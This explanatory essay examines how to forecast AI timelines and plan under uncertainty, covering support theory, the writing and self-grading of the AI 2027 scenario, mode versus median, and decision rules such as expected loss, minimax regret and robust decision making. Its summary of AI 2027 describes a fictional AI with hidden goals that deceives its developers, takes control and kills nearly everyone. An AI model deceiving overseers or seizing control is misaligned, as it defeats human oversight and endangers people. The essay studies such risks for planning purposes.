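Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation that covers both sets of results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which the theory calls its *support*, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

A vague description usually brings less to mind than a list of the specific possibilities it covers. Psychologists call replacing the description with the list *unpacking*. Unpacking an outcome therefore tends to make people judge it more likely, while unpacking the alternative makes them judge it less likely.

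Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and each has a support of 1 when someone thinks about it specifically. The other three together should have a support of 3, but grouped as "something else" they have only 2. Each outcome then gets a judged probability of 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, and the four add up to 133%. If there were only two outcomes with equal support, each would get 50% and the total would be 100%.

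Tetlock's experts had unpacked the break-up of Canada into several specific paths, so the theory predicts that their total probability would rise. The theory is also consistent with the Istanbul result, because a diplomatic break that follows an invasion can have more support than one with no stated cause. It doesn't predict which details will make a story seem more likely. A dull detail may add nothing, and one that doesn't fit the rest may make the story less believable.

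The theory also implies that people's probabilities for two exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that and proposed an extension. The effect of unpacking matters more for scenario writers. If a team describes rapid AI progress in 30 pages and slow progress in one paragraph, readers will probably give rapid progress too much weight.

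Someone who judges a whole story by how believable it feels may therefore overestimate its probability, which is the opposite error to the multi-stage fallacy.

### How *AI 2027* was written

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would plausibly come next. After reaching an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

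In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, and OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March. That autumn, researchers find signs that the company's latest AI has goals of its own, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI, which eventually takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee switches to systems that are easier to monitor, and humanity survives, but a small group holds enormous power.

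The authors wrote the race ending first and said they hadn't aimed for any particular outcome. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and found it harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad position. The presence of two endings therefore doesn't mean they are equally likely. Both also share the same events up to the autumn of 2027, so they differ only in what happens after very rapid progress and don't cover the possibility that progress is slower.

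Writing a story one period at a time may not produce the most likely story, even if the writers choose the most likely event at every step. Suppose governments have a 60% chance of staying out of AI development and a 40% chance of intervening. If they stay out, one of three equally likely developments follows, so each of those paths has a 20% chance overall. If they intervene, one development has a 90% chance of following, so that path has a 36% chance overall. A writer who always picks the most likely next step would choose a 20% path over the 36% one.

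### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* has AGI arriving in 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely single year, or *mode*. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the story came out.

The mode and the median differ when a distribution is skewed. AI can't arrive before today, but it could take decades, so forecasts of its arrival often have a long tail on the late side. Here is an invented example for a forecast made at the start of 2026:

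| Arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the chance that AI arrives that year is only 20%. The median is 2029. Someone who mistook 2027 for the median would put the chance of arrival by the end of that year at about 50% instead of 28%. The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time, since 2031–2035 as a single period is as likely as 2027.

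In a story with dates, AGI has to arrive in some year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But a title that is just a year looks like a prediction that AGI will arrive then, and many readers took it that way. titotal, who criticized the group's timelines model, complained of seeing people base life decisions on it.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the story and that he now usually said "around 2030". Some commentators treated this as a three-year delay, but his median had moved by only about two years. The other year came from comparing his new median, 2030, with the story's 2027, which was a mode. The group added a note to the story's website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year, and in January 2026 it complained that news articles had misreported how its forecasts had changed.

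The readers' mistake was easy to make. The authors had stated their uncertainty, but readers see the title before any note about medians, and the story shows only one course of events, not the range of possible ones.

### What the detail is good for

Saying what happens each month forces a writer to deal with contradictions that a summary can hide. Suppose a scenario has a company running a million copies of an AI while a blockade of Taiwan stops the supply of new chips. A summary could describe both as "rapid progress amid rising tension", but a writer who dates each event has to explain where the chips came from, and may have to drop one of the events.

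Detail also helps people see where they disagree. Two readers who dispute whether *AI 2027* is "realistic" may discover that one doubts AI could automate research so quickly, while the other accepts this but expects the government to step in sooner. They would need different evidence to change their minds. Much of titotal's criticism was possible because the authors had published the calculations behind their dates.

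A detailed story contains claims that people can check. *AI 2027* predicted, for instance, that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The leading models scored about 75% that August.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as in the story. The group later revised the figure towards 75%.

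If the story began in April 2025 and everything in it ran at a constant 65% of the original speed, the superhuman coder of March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in about November 2027. These dates show what the grades mean, but they aren't forecasts, because the pace could change and a few benchmarks and business figures may be a poor guide to how soon AI can automate research. Both dates are earlier than the mid-2028 median that Kokotajlo gave in April 2026 for an automated coder.

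The authors also did the grading themselves, and choosing different measures or averaging them differently would give a different pace. An independent grader would be a useful check, though the self-grading doesn't make the result suspicious, since they reported falling short.

The pace of AI progress has almost no bearing on the probability of the whole story. Taken literally, the story became false when its first dated prediction failed. Most of what makes it alarming, including the theft, the hidden goals and the committee's vote, either happens or doesn't, so it can't be measured as 65% of a predicted pace. Even if AI progress had matched the predicted pace exactly, that would have been only weak evidence that an AI would deceive its developers.

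The grades do provide evidence about the broader class of futures with very rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gave a superhuman coder a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They think a pace of 65–75% had a 30% chance of showing up in the 2025 data if that is going to happen, and a 45% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule lowers the 25% to

0.25 × 0.30 / (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.45) ≈ 18%.

The forecaster should be somewhat more doubtful than before, but someone who had given the class 18% for other reasons shouldn't treat the result as refuting *AI 2027*.

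### Using stories without being misled

Estimating the broad class before reading or writing the story is probably the simplest remedy. Tversky and Kahneman found some support for it when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group can't be larger, but 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. Small changes to the question reduced the error:

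| Version of the question | Students making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men are over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, also estimating how many are over 55 | 11% |

A forecaster can do the same with AI by imagining 1,000 futures. Suppose 200 of them have a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In 60 of those, a foreign government steals the leading model, and in 30 of the 60, the developer keeps using an AI that seems to have hidden goals. A story with all three events describes 3% of the futures. The reader can also see that another 170 futures have a superhuman coder but don't match the story. The format may help less here, though, because imaginary futures are harder to count than men in a survey.

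Authors could print probabilities like these at each branch of a story. Readers would then know whether the authors considered an event likely or included it to make a point. Estimating each branch separately brings back the risk of the multi-stage fallacy, so authors should also estimate the whole outcome directly and look for the reason if the two estimates disagree.

Writing several contrasting stories also helps, if they differ in the uncertainties that matter most. For *AI 2027*, a story in which progress stalls in 2026 would add more contrast than a third ending to the same events. Support theory predicts that describing such a future in equal detail would lower readers' estimates for rapid progress. But Tetlock's experts also considered several futures, and the sum of their probabilities rose to 158%. Anyone using a set of stories therefore needs to make the probabilities of the classes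 add up to 100% and compare them with the estimates made before reading.

Training may also reduce these errors. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour, during a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. It improved participants' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. The module was designed to improve probability judgements in general, so the result doesn't show how much less a trained forecaster would be swayed by a vivid story about AI.

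## How should scenarios of unequal likelihood guide decisions?

Preparing for rapid AI progress wastes money if progress is slow, but waiting could be disastrous if progress is rapid. The best choice depends on how likely each scenario is, how bad each mistake would be, and whether planners can change course later.

### Three decisions compared

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government can wait, prepare partially or prepare fully. The weights for slow, moderate and rapid progress are again 40%, 45% and 15%. The losses are in billions of pounds and include the cost of preparing.

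| Decision | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 19.5 | 80 |
| Prepare partially | 5 | 8 | 50 | 13.1 | 30 |
| Prepare fully | 20 | 15 | 20 | 17.75 | 20 |

The *expected loss* of a decision is its average loss, weighted by the probability of each scenario. For partial preparation it is 0.40 × 5 + 0.45 × 8 + 0.15 × 50 = 13.1, the lowest of the three decisions. Waiting has the highest expected loss because rapid progress, though unlikely, contributes 15 of its 19.5.

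A government that planned only for moderate progress, the most likely scenario, would also choose partial preparation, but partly by luck. If the loss from partial preparation in that scenario were 11 instead of 8, the government would wait, even though partial preparation would still have the lower expected loss (14.45). In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026), the philosopher who co-wrote the paper on flawed models, uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts to illustrate this problem. The forecasts imply a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. Someone who planned only for the next term would be ignoring 65% of the probability.

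The government doesn't need exact weights. If slow and moderate progress keep their ratio of 40 to 45 and rapid progress has a weight of r, the expected losses are:

- **Wait:** 5.3 × (1 − r) + 100r
- **Prepare partially:** 6.6 × (1 − r) + 50r
- **Prepare fully:** 17.4 × (1 − r) + 20r

Waiting is best if the chance of rapid progress, r, is below about 2.5%, and full preparation is best if it is above about 26%. Two officials who put r at 5% and 25% can therefore agree on partial preparation. But if they treat the three scenarios as equally likely, as some scenario planners advise, they should prepare fully.

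The losses can matter as much as the weights. Sarma and colleagues observe that the harm from preparing too much is easier to miss than the harm from preparing too little. For example, badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If such harms added 10 to the loss from full preparation under both slow and moderate progress, the chance of rapid progress would have to exceed 41%, instead of 26%, to justify full preparation.

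A government could also have reason to prepare more. Expected loss treats losing £50 billion as ten times as bad as losing £5 billion, but the government might struggle to recover from the larger loss. If it counted the 50 in the table as more than 81 for this reason, full preparation would be the better choice even at the original weights.

### Minimax regret

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The *regret* of a decision in a scenario is its loss minus the lowest loss available in that scenario. Partial preparation has a regret of 5 under slow progress, 0 under moderate progress and 30 under rapid progress. *Minimax regret* means choosing the decision whose largest regret is smallest, which here is full preparation.

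This rule appeals to people who don't trust the weights, but it ignores them even when they are reliable. If everyone agreed that rapid progress had only a 1% chance, a government following the rule would still prepare fully, at an expected loss of 17.4, compared with 6.2 for waiting. The choice also depends on which scenarios the table includes. Without the rapid scenario, the same government would wait.

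Adding an option that the government rejects can also change its choice. Suppose it could also dismiss its existing AI safety staff, which would save 15 if progress is slow but lose 10 if it is moderate and 120 if it is rapid. The largest regret of this option is 100, so the government rejects it. But the best result under slow progress is now a gain of 15, which raises the regret of full preparation from 20 to 35. The largest regret of partial preparation is still 30, so the government switches to partial preparation. Expected loss doesn't have this problem, because each option's average doesn't depend on the other options.

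*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview recorded in July 2026, lists 14 common mistakes, one of which is choosing a plan that minimises regret. Ord is mainly concerned with regret as an emotion. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, and they give that prospect more weight than its probability justifies. Minimax regret, which is a calculation, also ignores how likely the regret is.

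### Robust decision making

A government may be able to improve its options instead of choosing between the original three. That is the aim of *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in a RAND report in 2003. A robust strategy performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, though it need not be the best in any of them. For the government in the example, the steps would be:

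1. Propose a strategy, such as partial preparation.
2. Use a computer to test it in thousands of futures that differ in the speed of AI progress, the damage AI could do, and how quickly the government can react.
3. Find the futures in which the strategy does much worse than an alternative, and work out what they have in common. Here, most of them would involve rapid progress.
4. Revise the strategy to protect against those futures, and test it again.
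5. Stop when no affordable change helps much, and tell the decision-makers where the strategy would still fail.

In step 4, the government might decide to start with partial preparation and move to full preparation if it sees a warning sign. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of futures with rapid progress, and that moving to full preparation then reduces the loss from 50 to 30. The sign also appears in 10% of futures with moderate progress, where the unnecessary preparation raises the loss from 8 to 16. The expected losses for the revised strategy are:

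- **Slow:** 5
- **Moderate:** 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 16 = 8.8
- **Rapid:** 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34

The overall expected loss is 11.1, compared with 13.1 for partial preparation alone. Full preparation from the start is now better only if the chance of rapid progress is above about 42%. The officials can therefore disagree even more about the weights and still choose the same strategy. The strategy's remaining weakness is rapid progress without a warning, and the officials can look for other ways to reduce that risk.

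Critics object that the choice of futures reintroduces the weights. If an analyst generates 10,000 futures, half of them with rapid progress, and recommends the strategy that succeeds most often, the analyst has in effect given rapid progress a 50% chance. Lempert and colleagues reply that a probability can simply summarise results. For example, an analyst can report that one policy is better than another for anyone who thinks a certain outcome is more likely than not. This is true whether or not the outcome is likely.

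This is a good reply if the analyst reports the conditions in which a strategy fails. Doubling the number of futures with rapid progress changes the share of futures in which the strategy fails, but it doesn't change those conditions. The analyst still can't find failures in a kind of future that nobody included. Lempert and colleagues add that analysts who want to give decision-makers a precise forecast may understate the uncertainty, while analysts looking for weaknesses in a strategy have a reason to consider more futures.

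The method is less useful when protecting against one danger makes another worse. If a government can afford to prepare for cyberattacks or mass unemployment, but not both, knowing that each choice fails in some futures isn't enough to decide between them. The government also needs at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely.

### Weighting by influence

A researcher or charity usually decides where to add effort, not how a whole country should prepare. The expected benefit of effort aimed at a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by how much the effort would help if it occurred. Suppose rapid progress has a probability of 0.15 and moderate progress 0.45. An extra year of work aimed at rapid progress would prevent 4 units of harm if progress is rapid, and a year aimed at moderate progress would prevent 1 unit if it is moderate. The expected benefits are 0.15 × 4 = 0.60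 and 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so the year is better spent on rapid progress, even though it is less likely.

Because rapid progress is a third as likely as moderate progress, preparing for it is the better choice only if that work would be more than three times as effective. As more people do this work, they will probably use up the best opportunities. Once another year of it would prevent less than 3 units of harm under rapid progress, the next person should prepare for moderate progress instead. A large group should therefore usually divide its effort between scenarios, even if one person should concentrate on one.

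Ord thinks governments and academics should put more effort into preparing for early transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He is less sure that people already working on AI safety should focus more on early arrival, since they may be neglecting futures in which AI arrives late. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He counts AI as transformative when it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

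He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the interview, he adds that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value and still be worth doing if it would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternatives.

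Weighting the book's value by 80% accounts for the chance that it comes too late, but doesn't show whether the author could do more good with a quicker project. Suppose the book is worth 2 units if it comes out in time and nothing if it doesn't, so its average value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Suppose also that a quick project is worth 1 unit if AI arrives late and 5 units if AI arrives early, because few others are ready to help then. Its average value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the quick project is better even though AI will probably arrive late.

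Ord acknowledges that work on AI safety may be more valuable now because fewer people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. A commenter on his essay goes further and argues that most people should focus on early AI, because it is easier to plan for a world similar to today's, and because work aimed at early AI tends to help more if AI arrives late than work aimed at late AI helps if it arrives early. That would be a strong argument if true, but it probably depends on the work. Plans for controlling a particular AI system may be useless in ten years, while a team that has learned to test AI systems could still be valuable.

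### When should people do which work?

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considered the same problem much earlier. It describes people as nearsighted about time, because distant dangers are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may later learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. This is a reason to leave specialised research until later.

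Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. Changing a movement's direction helps more if it happens sooner, and people who learn a skill early have more years to use it. An hour spent recruiting might lead to 100 hours of work by others. Some research has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord thought it plausible that timing could change the value of work tenfold in either direction, though this was a judgement, not a measurement.

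In 2014 he recommended concentrating on direction, skills and recruitment for the next decade and doing more specialised research later. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by about 2040, then 26 years away. His current median, for a different milestone, is 2038, which is 12 years away. By his own reasoning, the case for delaying specialised research is now much weaker, and recruits have less time to become useful.

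### Planning for convenient worlds

Weighting by influence can become an excuse for planning around whatever future people prefer. A minister who dislikes regulation could say that government has most influence if AI progress is slow, and plan only for slow progress. Researchers with a favourite technique could assume that they have ten years, that AI companies will cooperate, and that the technique works on more powerful AI. If each assumption has a 50% chance given the ones before it, all three hold in only 12.5% of futures. To be the better choice, their work would have to do more than eight times as much good in those futures as an alternative that works equally well in all futures.

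Ord rejects treating uncertainty as a reason not to act. He compares it to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because experts also consider it credible that it won't. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn against planning around comfortable futures. They say experience suggests that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones.

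A planner can guard against this mistake by estimating a scenario's probability before considering how much influence they would have in it. They should also count what the plan would do in every other scenario. Suppose rapid AI progress has a probability of 0.15, and emergency rules would prevent 4 units of harm if it happens but cause 1 unit by delaying useful technology if it doesn't. The rules' expected benefit is 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25. A planner who considered only rapid progress would miss that the rules are expected to do more harm than good.

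Ord suggests that governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible timescale, while individuals specialise in what they do best. But there may be nobody in charge of the overall division of work. If thousands of people each choose the scenario in which they expect to have the most influence, they may all choose the same one.

### Triggers for changing course

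The RAND report that advises preparing for serious but uncertain events also separates policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timescale. A government should train technical staff and build the capacity to test AI systems in any case, but strict near-term safety requirements make more sense if powerful AI could arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about timing openly and setting *triggers*, observable events that would make planners reconsider them.

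The report's examples include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume advanced AI is far away. The choice of trigger also depends on the policy:

- **Security:** governments should respond when AI demonstrates a dangerous ability. A system that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it.
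- **Research and infrastructure:** support should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- **Jobs:** governments can respond to observed changes in employment and wages, but they need to build retraining and benefit systems in advance.

The software trigger may be met soon. In February 2026, METR found that AI succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours. If that task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, about 11 months after that measurement. A test result wouldn't prove that AI can handle whole projects reliably, but planners should decide now who would do the reassessment and what they could change.

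Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response to a milestone automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them dramatically changed policy. People also dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. This caution is sensible, but a trigger that leads only to another discussion may achieve little. A government could agree in advance on some inexpensive steps, such as an emergency review within 30 days, and leave larger decisions until it understands the situation.

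AI companies have adopted stronger versions, known as *if-then commitments*, in which a specified AI capability triggers specified safety measures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that an AI system has crossed one. It also reports that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. So a company can define a trigger clearly and still not respond as it first promised.

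### Stress tests in the British government

A *stress test* checks how a policy would perform under difficult conditions. GO-Science offers its five AI scenarios to government departments for this purpose and asks officials to consider what each one would mean for their own area. It also suggests using them for contingency planning and early warning. GO-Science says departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely, but it gives no examples of policies that changed as a result.

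Suppose a department wants to test a plan to retrain 50,000 people a year against three scenarios. In Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs, the programme might have empty places. In Augmented Growth, it could help workers move into new roles. In Transformation Economy, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, so the programme could run out of places or train people for work that AI soon takes over. The department might respond by making the programme easy to expand and updating the courses every few months.

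This resembles steps 2 to 4 of robust decision making, but with five futures instead of thousands. It takes much less work, and officials don't need a computer model. However, a policy can pass all five tests and still fail in a future outside the set, such as a long stall in AI progress.

### Capability-based planning

Mengesha and colleagues, who work on AI governance at Arcadia Impact and the University of Oxford, propose *capability-based planning*, in which a government asks which abilities it would need across many possible crises. Defence planners already use this method. The British risk register instead ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza was at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

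The August 2026 paper covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, the team chose three yes-or-no factors, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. The aim was to avoid favouring the most familiar danger. Of 15 planning scenarios the American government used in the 2000s, for example, 12 were about terrorism.

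The team also listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off deployed AI systems. For each scenario, a rater considers whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can rank the capabilities by counting the scenarios in which each one meets a chosen rule:

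- **No regret:** it is at least partly effective, without severe side effects.
- **Do no harm:** it is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort.
- **No substitute:** it is at least partly effective, and nothing could replace it.
- **Worst case:** it meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence.
- **Decisive only:** it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects.

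In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the "decisive only" rule, cutting off deployed AI systems ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%. Governments would have to prepare nearly all of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, with no substitutes.

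Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay similar in a larger study, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules use the same ratings and count any capability that is at least partly effective, so some agreement is to be expected. The fifth rule, which has a stricter standard for effectiveness, gave a clearly different ranking. With so few ratings, the pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that any capability deserves priority. The team treats the results as illustrative.

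The method also gives every scenario the same weight. Suppose one capability helps in 20 of 28 scenarios and another helps only in the other eight. The first scores 71% and the second 29%, but if the eight scenarios have half of the probability, each capability is equally likely to be useful. The team acknowledges that the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of factors, it chose the more severe one, which may be one reason the set fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

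The ratings can show that a capability would be useful, but not how much to spend on it or when. This hardly matters for some of the paper's proposals, such as deciding in advance which agency would lead the response to each kind of crisis, because they cost so little. An expensive capability, such as a system for cutting off dangerous AI, is worth building only if a crisis is likely enough to justify the cost. Judging that requires the same calculation as in the earlier sea wall example.
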